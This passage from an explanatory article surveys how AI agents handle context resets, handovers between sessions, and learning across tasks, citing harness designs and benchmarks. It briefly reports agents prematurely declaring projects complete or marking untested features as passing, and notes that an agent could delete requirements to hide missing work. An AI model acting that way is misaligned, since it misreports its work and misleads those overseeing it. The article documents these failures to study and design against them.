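| Summary and verifier | 67.81 | 15.35 |
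| Discard-all and verifier | 72.87 | 16.82 |

The best combination, discard-all with a verifier, gained 6.8 points on LoHoSearch and 14.0 on BrowseComp, or 8% and 34% of the room for improvement. On LoHoSearch, discard-all alone added only 2.4 points, and the verifier added another 4.4. On BrowseComp, the reset contributed more than the verifier, 8.3 points compared with 5.8. Zhao and colleagues did not match the budgets of these strategies, so extra steps may explain part of even the smaller gain.

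They explain the difference by the length and complexity of the searches. Correct runs on LoHoSearch took an average of 61 tool calls, compared with 35 on BrowseComp. Suppose a window has room for 60 calls. The agent can answer a question that needs 40 in one good attempt, even after many failed ones. But with discard-all it can't answer a question that needs 90, however often it restarts, because the harness deletes the early findings before the agent can combine them with the later ones. The agent also loses its list of rejected candidates and may spend the next window rejecting them again.

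This can't be the whole explanation for LoHoSearch, because the model sometimes solves its questions in a single run. Zhao and colleagues ran V4-Flash 16 separate times on each question. It succeeded in 9.3% of runs, and at least one of the 16 runs was right on 38.3% of the questions. If every question were equally difficult and the runs independent, the latter figure would be 79%. Repeated attempts therefore help with some questions, but the model failed many others in all 16 runs. Choosing among the attempts is also a problem. Taking the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 24.6%, whereas picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 38.3%.

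Other tests show the same limit. Su and colleagues found that, on two tests that require searching for and inspecting images, discard-all lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 24.7% on one and from 23.3% to 21.8% on the other. Keeping the earlier images in compressed form raised the scores to 31.7% and 28.5%, which suggests that the agent needed evidence the reset had deleted. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, report that two ways of summarising the history raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by about 4 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but by only 0.4 and 1.3 points on DeepSearchQA. DeepSearchQA tasks require complete lists of answers, so a summary that drops an item the agent has found makes its answer incomplete.

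### What to keep when restarting

A search agent can escape a bad plan without losing everything it has learned. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a harness that keeps recent rounds of work and folds away older ones, then clears everything if the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. This combination beat clearing alone at every compute budget tested and reached 75.9 on BrowseComp. Lin and colleagues list the same model at 62.0 without context management.

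When the agent's context reached the limit, Feng and colleagues' system tried discard-all, a summary, and keeping only the last five turns. It ran each option for three more turns, then had the model pick the most promising continuation. GPT-OSS-120B scored 60.0 on BrowseComp this way, compared with 50.5 with discard-all alone and 51.0 when the system picked a continuation at random. Most of the gain over discard-all therefore came from letting the model see where each option led before choosing.

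*Traverse* (2026) trains a model to decide when to reset and what to carry over. In one example, the model identified that it was working through a list of candidates inefficiently. It saved the facts it had verified, the candidates it had rejected and its reasons for rejecting them, then restarted with a different plan. This keeps the negative results that discard-all deletes, but a candidate wrongly rejected before the reset may never be reconsidered.

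## Projects that run over many sessions

A search agent can clear its history and start again from the question because one good line of search may be enough to answer it. Building a large application takes more work than fits in one context window, so each session has to continue the work of the one before. An agent that restarted from the original request after every reset would never get past the early stages.

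An agent starting a new session needs to have the goal, any limits the user set, what already works, which earlier attempts failed, and the reasons for the design. The code in the working directory preserves little of this beyond what already works. A half-built program doesn't show which features are still to come. An odd-looking piece of code may be there because the obvious version crashed, and without a record of the reason, an agent may tidy it up and bring the crash back.

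### How handovers fail

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. The company had its Claude models build web applications from short requests, such as one for a clone of its chat site, claude.ai. Even Opus 4.5, a leading coding model at the time, did not produce a professional-quality application when the harness ran it in a loop across many context windows, although the harness could compact the history so that, in principle, an agent could keep working indefinitely.

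The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation, guessed what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Compaction did not prevent this, because the summary sometimes lacked clear instructions for continuing.

Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much had already been built and declare the job done. This mistake is easy to make when the agent has the code but no full statement of the goal, since an application with a third of its intended features can look complete. Agents also marked features as finished too early, after running small tests of the code or sending a request to the server, without noticing that the feature didn't work for someone using it in a browser. An agent can make this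 mistake even with its full history, but a reset makes it harder to correct because the agent in the next session can't tell how carefully the feature was checked.

### Files that carry a project across resets

Anthropic's remedy gives the first session a different prompt from all the later ones. The model, tools and system prompt stay the same, but this "initialising agent" sets up the project instead of building features. It creates:

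- a feature list, which expands the user's request into specific requirements
- a progress file, in which each session records what it did
- a script that starts the application
- a repository in Git, a version-control system that stores every saved change with a message and can restore earlier versions

The list for the claude.ai clone had over 200 features. Each entry described something a user should be able to do, gave steps for testing it, and started with its "passes" field set to false. An agent in a later session could therefore see how much work remained, even if the application looked finished.

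Each of those later sessions follows much the same routine:

1. It checks which directory it is working in.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important unfinished feature.
4. It starts the application and tests the basics. In the clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
5. It repairs anything broken, then builds the one feature it picked and tests it in a browser as a user would.
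6. It marks the feature as passing, saves the change in Git with a descriptive message, and updates the progress file.

Testing the application before adding a feature matters because building on broken code can make the damage worse and harder to trace. The agent can use Git to restore the last working version if its own change goes wrong.

In the prompt, Anthropic tells the agent to change only whether each feature in the list is marked as passing, since an agent that deleted a requirement could hide a missing feature from every later session. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. The restriction comes close to DeChant's recommendation that agents should not be able to edit their memories, although here only an instruction prevents the agent from doing so.

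According to Anthropic, the agent performed much better once it had browser tools for testing. However, Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through these tools, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

The post gives no success rates and does not compare runs with and without each file, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. It also doesn't show whether the approach works beyond web applications. But the approach takes little time to try. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

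### What reorientation costs

A session that starts by reading notes and running tests has less of its window left for new work. Suppose a project needs W tokens of new work, each window holds C tokens, and each session spends r tokens finding its bearings. Then

sessions = W / (C − r), rounded up

overhead = sessions × r / W

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 2,000,000 tokens of new work (W) and each session uses 20,000 tokens for reorientation (r). A 200,000-token window leaves 180,000 tokens for new work, so the project takes 12 sessions. Reorientation then uses 240,000 tokens, or 12% of W. With a 50,000-token window, each session has 30,000 tokens for new work, so the project takes 67 sessions and reorientation uses 67% of W.

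More handovers also mean more chances to lose information. Suppose a fact has a 0.98 probability of surviving each handover, and no later session can rediscover it once it is lost. The probability that it survives the 11 handovers between 12 sessions is 0.98¹¹, or 0.80, and the probability that it survives 66 handovers is 0.26. The table shows two more cases.

| Window | Reorientation per session | Sessions | Overhead | Chance that the fact survives |
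|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 3% | 0.96 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 12 | 12% | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67 | 67% | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 11% | 0.41 |

In the last row, briefer notes make the small window slightly more efficient than a window four times as large with the longer notes. They help much less with preserving the fact, which still has to be passed on through 44 handovers, and briefer notes would probably keep fewer facts each time.

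The survival figures assume that every session rewrites the record, as in a chain of summaries, and 0.98 may be too high for such a chain. In the ProgramBench runs that Salle and colleagues studied, the first summary alone left out nearly a third of the rules the agent had received. A file that no session rewrites does not lose content this way, which is a good reason to write the feature list at the start and leave it unchanged. An agent can still fail to read the file or act on it.

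Tests help agents recover lost facts. If every note about handling empty files disappears but a test covers that case, the next agent to break it will see the test fail. The reasons behind a design and the approaches that didn't work are harder to capture in tests, so they depend most on the notes.

### Whether newer models still need resets

Anthropic's later posts give another reason for its early use of resets, besides the limited size of the context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it believed was the end of its context, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to stop this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent from a structured handover did stop it, but it used more tokens and added delay and complexity.

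In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic Labs described a newer harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time, in sprints. An evaluator clicks through the running application, grades it and reports faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on what will count as done. They communicate through files, so the agreement is stored outside both agents' contexts.

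Rajasekaran dropped resets from this harness because Opus 4.5 had largely stopped finishing early, and instead ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same change, reporting that resets had become "dead weight" when the company ran its older harness on Opus 4.5.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. Rajasekaran kept the planner, because without it the generator built an application with fewer features, and kept the evaluator, which now checked the work after the generator had finished building. In a music-production application that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

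These conclusions come from a handful of builds judged largely by the developer. In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the harness's game was playable. But the harness cost over 20 times as much and added a planner and an evaluator, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of persistent state.

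Opus 4.5 failed with compaction in November, when it had only a short request to work from, and succeeded with it in March, when it had a detailed specification, agreed tests and an evaluator. This suggests that a good record of the project mattered more than a cleared context window, though Anthropic did not vary the two separately. Compaction removes most of the history, so even a project in one "continuous" session depends on what its summaries and files preserve.

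Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents tries to avoid permanently discarding information because, as *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. The service stores a full log of each session outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one resumes from the last recorded event. But a log may not help by itself, since saving the full history to a file did not improve scores in Salle and colleagues' experiments.

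Anthropic has continued to remove scaffolding as its models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. That prompt held general instructions, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without records of a particular project. Training can teach a model better working habits, but not what a user requested in an earlier session. A talk by Anthropic staff, written up by AI Engineer (2026), still lists durable sessions among the things long-running agents need.

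### A compiler built in nearly 2,000 sessions

The largest of these projects started every session fresh. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run.

Whenever an agent's session ended, a short script started another in a new container (an isolated computing environment) with the same prompt and a copy of the shared Git repository. The agent chose a task and claimed it by writing a small file with the task's name, so that no other agent would take it. When it finished, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. No agent was assigned to manage the others. The repository held everything that passed from one session to the next: the code, its history, the tests, the claims, and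 the agents' notes on progress and failed approaches.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. That averages about a million tokens read, 70,000 written and $10 spent per session. Without internet access, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families, along with the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

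Carlini found that a new agent spent significant time orienting itself, especially on a large project. Reading the whole finished compiler would take about a million tokens, at roughly ten tokens a line, so a new agent had to rely on notes to find the part it needed. Carlini told the agents to keep extensive documentation and progress files and update them often.

The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the agent's context window, and sent the details to a log file with each error on a single searchable line. Claude had little sense of time and would spend hours on testing, so a fast option ran a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when something that used to work had broken. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the files.

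Shared records were not enough when the agents could not divide the work. Compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by adding a test that used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

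Near the end, new features and repairs frequently broke older ones. Stricter automatic tests helped, but Carlini could not fully fix the problem and judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The agents never got the code that starts Linux on x86 processors under the 32-kilobyte limit. Their version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler hands that step to GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

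The project shows that a model can build something far larger than its context window when good tests and a shared repository preserve the state. Carlini did not run a version whose agents kept their histories, so we can't tell how much the resets hurt the work. The result also depended heavily on the model, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

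### Code that gets worse with each change

An agent that inherits only the code from earlier sessions has to work with every poor decision in it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files from the previous one, in a fresh container and without the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests.

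In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that writes Python's details into every part of the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because each checkpoint's tests include all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for new requirements were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests for core features were counted.

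The researchers also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 such paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

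Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history. The growth figures for the open-source projects are medians.

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
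| Share whose erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are not directly comparable, because a step for an agent is a substantial new feature, while a step for an open-source project is a sampled change that may be tiny. The difference in average quality is harder to dismiss, since only 18 of the 473 projects were as verbose as the average agent program.

In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the number of paths through it rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a handwritten loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a shared function. Carlini also saw agents tend to duplicate code, and assigned one of the compiler agents to merge the duplicates.

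Asking for better code helped at the start. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and the prompt lowered the share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. A prompt that made the agent plan first also improved quality but lowered that share to 8.2%.

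Orlanski and colleagues did not test an agent with its full history, so it is unclear whether lost memory causes the decay. An agent that can't see why a function was written the way it is may find it safer to add another branch than to redesign it, but an agent with that history might do the same. Running the same problems with the earlier conversation kept, or with a file of design notes, would measure the state gain directly.

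The decay also seems to have done less immediate harm than the measures suggest. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Code length correlated more strongly with cost (0.50). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. This could be because agents need more work to reorient themselves as the code grows, although later checkpoints may simply be harder.

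### Projects outside software

Software suits this way of working because the code preserves much of the state and can be tested. Planning a long trip or working through a chain of proofs offers fewer such aids, and there is much less evidence about how agents manage these tasks. The closest evidence comes from chains of related tasks, which are far shorter than the compiler project.

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who books hotel A for $200 and plans to switch if hotel B becomes cheaper. Days later, B drops to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. To decide correctly, the agent has to recover both the booking and its cancellation terms.

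FlowState keeps a separate record for each requirement, finding, judgement and finished piece of work. The records link to one another and to the original tool results. When a new request arrives, the agent sees only a list of short summaries. It can open any record in full and follow the links, for example from the decision to book hotel A to the cancellation policy.

Li, Li and colleagues compared this with keeping the whole history in context, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. Success means completing the whole chain, while the progress score gives partial credit.

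| Task | Success, full history | Success, FlowState | Progress, full history | Progress, FlowState | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for items that must go together | 0.0% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 42.9% | −15% |
| Planning a group trip | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 12.6% | −44% |
| Mathematics | 30.0% | 37.5% | 50.4% | 55.5% | −73% |
| Physics | 55.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% | −52% |

The agent did better with the organised records than with the full history on every measure here, and it used fewer tokens. Some of the gains were small, and the one in physics may be a single extra problem, since every success rate reported there is a multiple of 5%. In shopping, the share of progress doubled, which is less likely to be chance. But the agent almost never finished a whole shopping or travel task with either kind of memory, so forgetting was probably not its only difficulty.

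## Learning from earlier tasks

The sessions of a long project share a goal and a set of files, but separate tasks may share neither. Some of the harm from resetting an agent between tasks appears only over a series of them. An agent that resets after every task may fix each bug competently but still have to search for the test files on its fiftieth bug, as it did on its first. Every database and game opponent is also unfamiliar to it, however often it has encountered them.

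Familiarity helps people work much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed programmers on five issues from one of its own code repositories for its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. METR rates AI models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points out that the models' results on these issues fitted METR's general trend only when task length was based on the contractors' times. A model rated at one hour by the contractors' times would rate at 3 to 12 minutes by the maintainers'. The sample is tiny, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers, so memory of the code may not explain the whole gap.

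### Six series with something to learn

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench to measure the corresponding loss in AI systems. It contains 301 problems in six series:

- Sales prediction: each year, the agent sees the past year's sales from one of a furniture retailer's three stores and forecasts five years of demand across all three.
- Spectrum monitoring: the agent reads radio scans and reports every transmitter that uses the band, including those that are silent at the moment.
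- Database exploration: the agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database with as few queries as possible.
- Codebase adaptation: the agent fixes bugs in two Python projects in as few steps as possible.
- Cohort studies: the agent estimates how long patients with a fictional disease survive, from studies that measure different variables under different names.
- Poker: the agent plays against opponents with fixed habits.

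In the sales series, for example, the agent has to discover structure such as the growth rates behind the furniture sales. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that a system could learn from it. Nearly every system went through each series five times while keeping its state, usually with the problems in a different order, and once with a reset before every problem.

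The simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, gained the most. It captured 25.4% of its headroom, the room for improvement above its own stateless score. The table breaks this figure down, with percentages calculated from the published scores. Cohort scores are in bits of information gained over a naive estimate, and poker scores are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per hand.

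| Series | Problems | Maximum score | Stateless score | Score with history | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales prediction | 12 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Database exploration | 40 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Cohort studies | 20 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | 9.49 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 3% |

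Sales prediction supplies nearly half of the average. Over the other five series, the system captured only 16%.

The maximum scores also overstate the room for improvement. To reach the maximum in the database series, a system would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without running any exploratory queries. No amount of learning makes that possible, so the system learned more than 25.4% of what it could have learned.

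### Where experience helped

In spectrum monitoring, a scan shows only the transmitters active during it. A transmitter at 395 MHz may appear in two of the first six scans and then fall silent, but the agent should keep reporting that part of the band as occupied. The score is the overlap between the reported and the true occupied frequencies, divided by the total range that either covers. Without state, all twelve systems scored about 0.22 regardless of model, because no model can detect a transmitter that is missing from the scan. With its full history, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51.

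Sales prediction is similar. The retailer's data warehouse deletes old records, so an agent that resets may have to forecast sales in Chicago from one year of data about New York. An agent that keeps its state can accumulate records from all three stores. It also keeps its working directory from year to year, so it can save its data and fitted models as files.

In both series, the agent needs data that it saw once and can't get again, and theory predicts the largest losses in that situation. A coding agent can search the repository again, so memory mainly saves it steps. A fix that uses 11 of the 40 permitted steps scores 0.75, and one that uses 6 scores 0.875. Asawa and colleagues class the gain in the coding series as minimal. That seems to slightly understate the gain for the top system, whose average rose from 0.37 to 0.51, but four of the twelve systems did worse with their state than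 without it.

In the poker task, the agent must learn how its opponent plays. One opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, so the agent should bet heavily on strong hands and never bluff. Another folds too easily, and a third bets too freely. The opponent changes four times over the 120 hands, and two opponents return later. Sonnet 4.6 won 0.96 big blinds per hand with a notepad that it rewrote as it played, compared with 2.64 when it remembered nothing. Notes about one opponent may have misled it against the next, but this is a guess.

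Seven of the twelve systems did worse with state in the cohort studies, where the agent never sees its score between studies and so gets little indication that its approach is wrong. The system with the lowest score, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, had the largest gain. Its total improved from −1.58 to −0.78, which is still worse than the naive estimate. A ranking by gain alone would make it look like the best learner.

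### A database that changes halfway

The database series shows in detail what an agent can learn and how that knowledge goes out of date. The data are Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. The database is deliberately awkward in ways that real ones often are. Column names are abbreviated, such as "prc" for price. Electronics prices are in cents, while prices in the other two groups are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and one column of ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

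Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. From earlier questions, an agent may already know that the electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, and that 1 means yes. One query then gives the answer, 18,743. A correct answer scores

1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

so this agent scores 0.93. An agent that has to find these facts again might need three queries, for a score of 0.80.

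That saving is small compared with the points lost to a wrong answer, which scores 0. Suppose an agent doesn't know that electronics prices are in cents. It may report that a $20 cable costs $2,000, and it gets no error message because the query runs normally. Most of the gain in this series seems to come from avoiding failures. The top system's scores frequently dropped to zero in stateless runs, while its minimum score was steadier in runs with history.

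After question 20, the designers migrate the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. For electronics, they add a column, "prc_v2", with updated prices but keep the old price column, "prc". An agent that relies on its earlier knowledge will query "prc", get a plausible number and give a wrong answer. For musical instruments, they move review dates into separate year and month columns and blank 30% of the old entries, so a count based on the old column comes out too low.

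Always switching to the newest information doesn't work either. The office reviews gain a new column for verified purchases, for example, but it is filled in for only 70% of rows. Many of the old facts still hold, so the agent has to check each one separately. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

### Full history and dedicated memory systems

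Asawa and colleagues compared keeping the full history with several ways of managing memory. Systems with a notepad rewrite their notes as they work. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant to each step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. The coding harnesses Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex hold one long conversation and compact it when necessary.

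The table compares the gains in the paper with those on the public leaderboard for Asawa and colleagues' benchmark. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and none of the newer models.

| System | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
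| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
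| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

The full history did better than most of the dedicated memory systems, and the most expensive of those, ACE, was among the weakest. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, although its final scores were lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad than with the full history. The full history also benefits from the series being short, with tens of problems in most cases. An agent that worked through thousands would eventually run out of room for its history.

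The order of the top two systems is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 25.4 ± 3.6 for Sonnet with its full history and 23.9 ± 5.7 for Claude Code, and the leaderboard lists them as tied. These intervals are also too narrow, because they include the variation between stateful runs but not the variation in the stateless baselines, each of which ran only once. In the codebase series, GPT-5.4's stateless total ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the system around it. That spread is larger than four of the five gains measured for GPT-5.4 in the series. Some of the spread may come from real differences between the systems, but some is probably luck.

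The two sets of figures differ most for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, whose gain is twice as high on the leaderboard as in the paper. The cohort studies lower its average in the paper. It lost the equivalent of 48% of its headroom in that series and gained an average of 19% in the other five. The paper and the leaderboard give identical scores for spectrum monitoring, so the discrepancies must come from other series or from how the averages were calculated.

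### Stability and plasticity

Most of the series have stages, such as the periods before and after the database migration. Asawa and colleagues use the changes between stages to split each system's normalised gain into two parts:

normalised gain = stability + plasticity

Stability is the gain on the first problem of each stage, where the agent has only its experience of earlier stages. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, where the agent has already seen some of the current stage. Each counts in proportion to the number of problems it covers.

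A system with high plasticity and low stability adapts quickly but carries little over from one stage to the next. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history both behaved this way. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but was slower to take in new information. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history showed the most plasticity.

The stability figures depend on very few problems. In the database series, only questions 1 and 21 count toward them. Nothing comes before question 1, so the result depends only on question 21, though the question in that position varies between runs because the order does. Stability would therefore be only a small part of the total even if a system remembered everything.

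In a sales example, one agent abandoned a sound long-run view because of a single score. After scoring 0.945 for one year's forecasts, it decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When its next score was 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The score covered 75 forecasts, so the agent could not tell from it whether its bed frame forecast had been too high or too low.

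Another agent had useful notes but didn't apply them. It had seen cohort studies that measured family history, education and a blood protein. The 15th study lacked these variables, and the agent concluded that the 28 patient groups defined by them "don't apply here". It gave all 28 the same survival estimates and scored almost nothing.

### Practice at a board game

The best evidence for newer models comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the same opening part of the game up to 30 times. They could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

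Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few kinds of deck, even though they could use most of their games to experiment. When the researchers supplied a strategy guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, so part of the problem was that they didn't write useful advice for themselves.

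Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a later method of measuring learning. A model plays ten games, and its score is the better of the last two. The researchers subtract the score the same model gets when it plays only two games and has to do well immediately. This differs from a state gain because the model can keep notes in both conditions, and only the amount of practice changes. Epoch AI judged that removing the notes altogether would be impractical because the models compact their history several times in each game.

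In July 2026, these learning scores were around zero or negative. An outside audit that month found that models wrote notes that contradicted themselves and were full of anecdotes. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after ten games than after two, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The comparison with people is only approximate, because Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a player's first two games and last two.

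The amount of history a model kept also affected scores, but the effect differed between models. When the harness compacted history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

### Stored skills in a strategy game

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stored advice in Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of partly random battles. For each decision, the harness writes a new prompt containing instructions, the current position and the relevant rules, but no transcript of earlier decisions. In some versions, the prompt also includes skills, which are short guides that appear in particular situations, such as a boss fight. Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games with each version at the easiest difficulty.

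| Stored material | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None, reduced prompt | 3 | 70.4 |
| None, full prompt | 4 | 69.6 |
| Skills written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Skills filled in from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Skills written by people, plus summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

In the main comparison, the system won 3 games without skills and 6 with them. If skills made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The two versions also used different prompts. With the same prompt, the system won 4 games without skills and 6 with them. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, the researchers would need more than 40 games per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

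The test is also weak evidence about learning, because people supplied the skills or the templates for them, and the agent could not save anything new. Only the summaries of earlier games came from experience, and they added no wins. In separate runs, agents moved up a difficulty level after each win. The highest level attempted was 6 to 8 for agents that could save lessons between games and 2 to 4 for those that could not, though this measure also depends on luck and the number of games played.

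Experience stored from one model may not help another either. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the skills and summaries from the Gemini version and had each play five games. Qwen 3.6's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8, and neither model won a game.

Newer models may not need such help at the easiest setting. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of games at that setting. They win at most 20% of games at the hardest setting, which leaves much more room for experience to help.

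### Whether AI workers need to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that AI workers are severely limited by their inability to learn on the job. People are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than a new employee, but over six months only the employee improves. Users can adjust the model's instructions, but this is a poor substitute for what an employee learns through experience.

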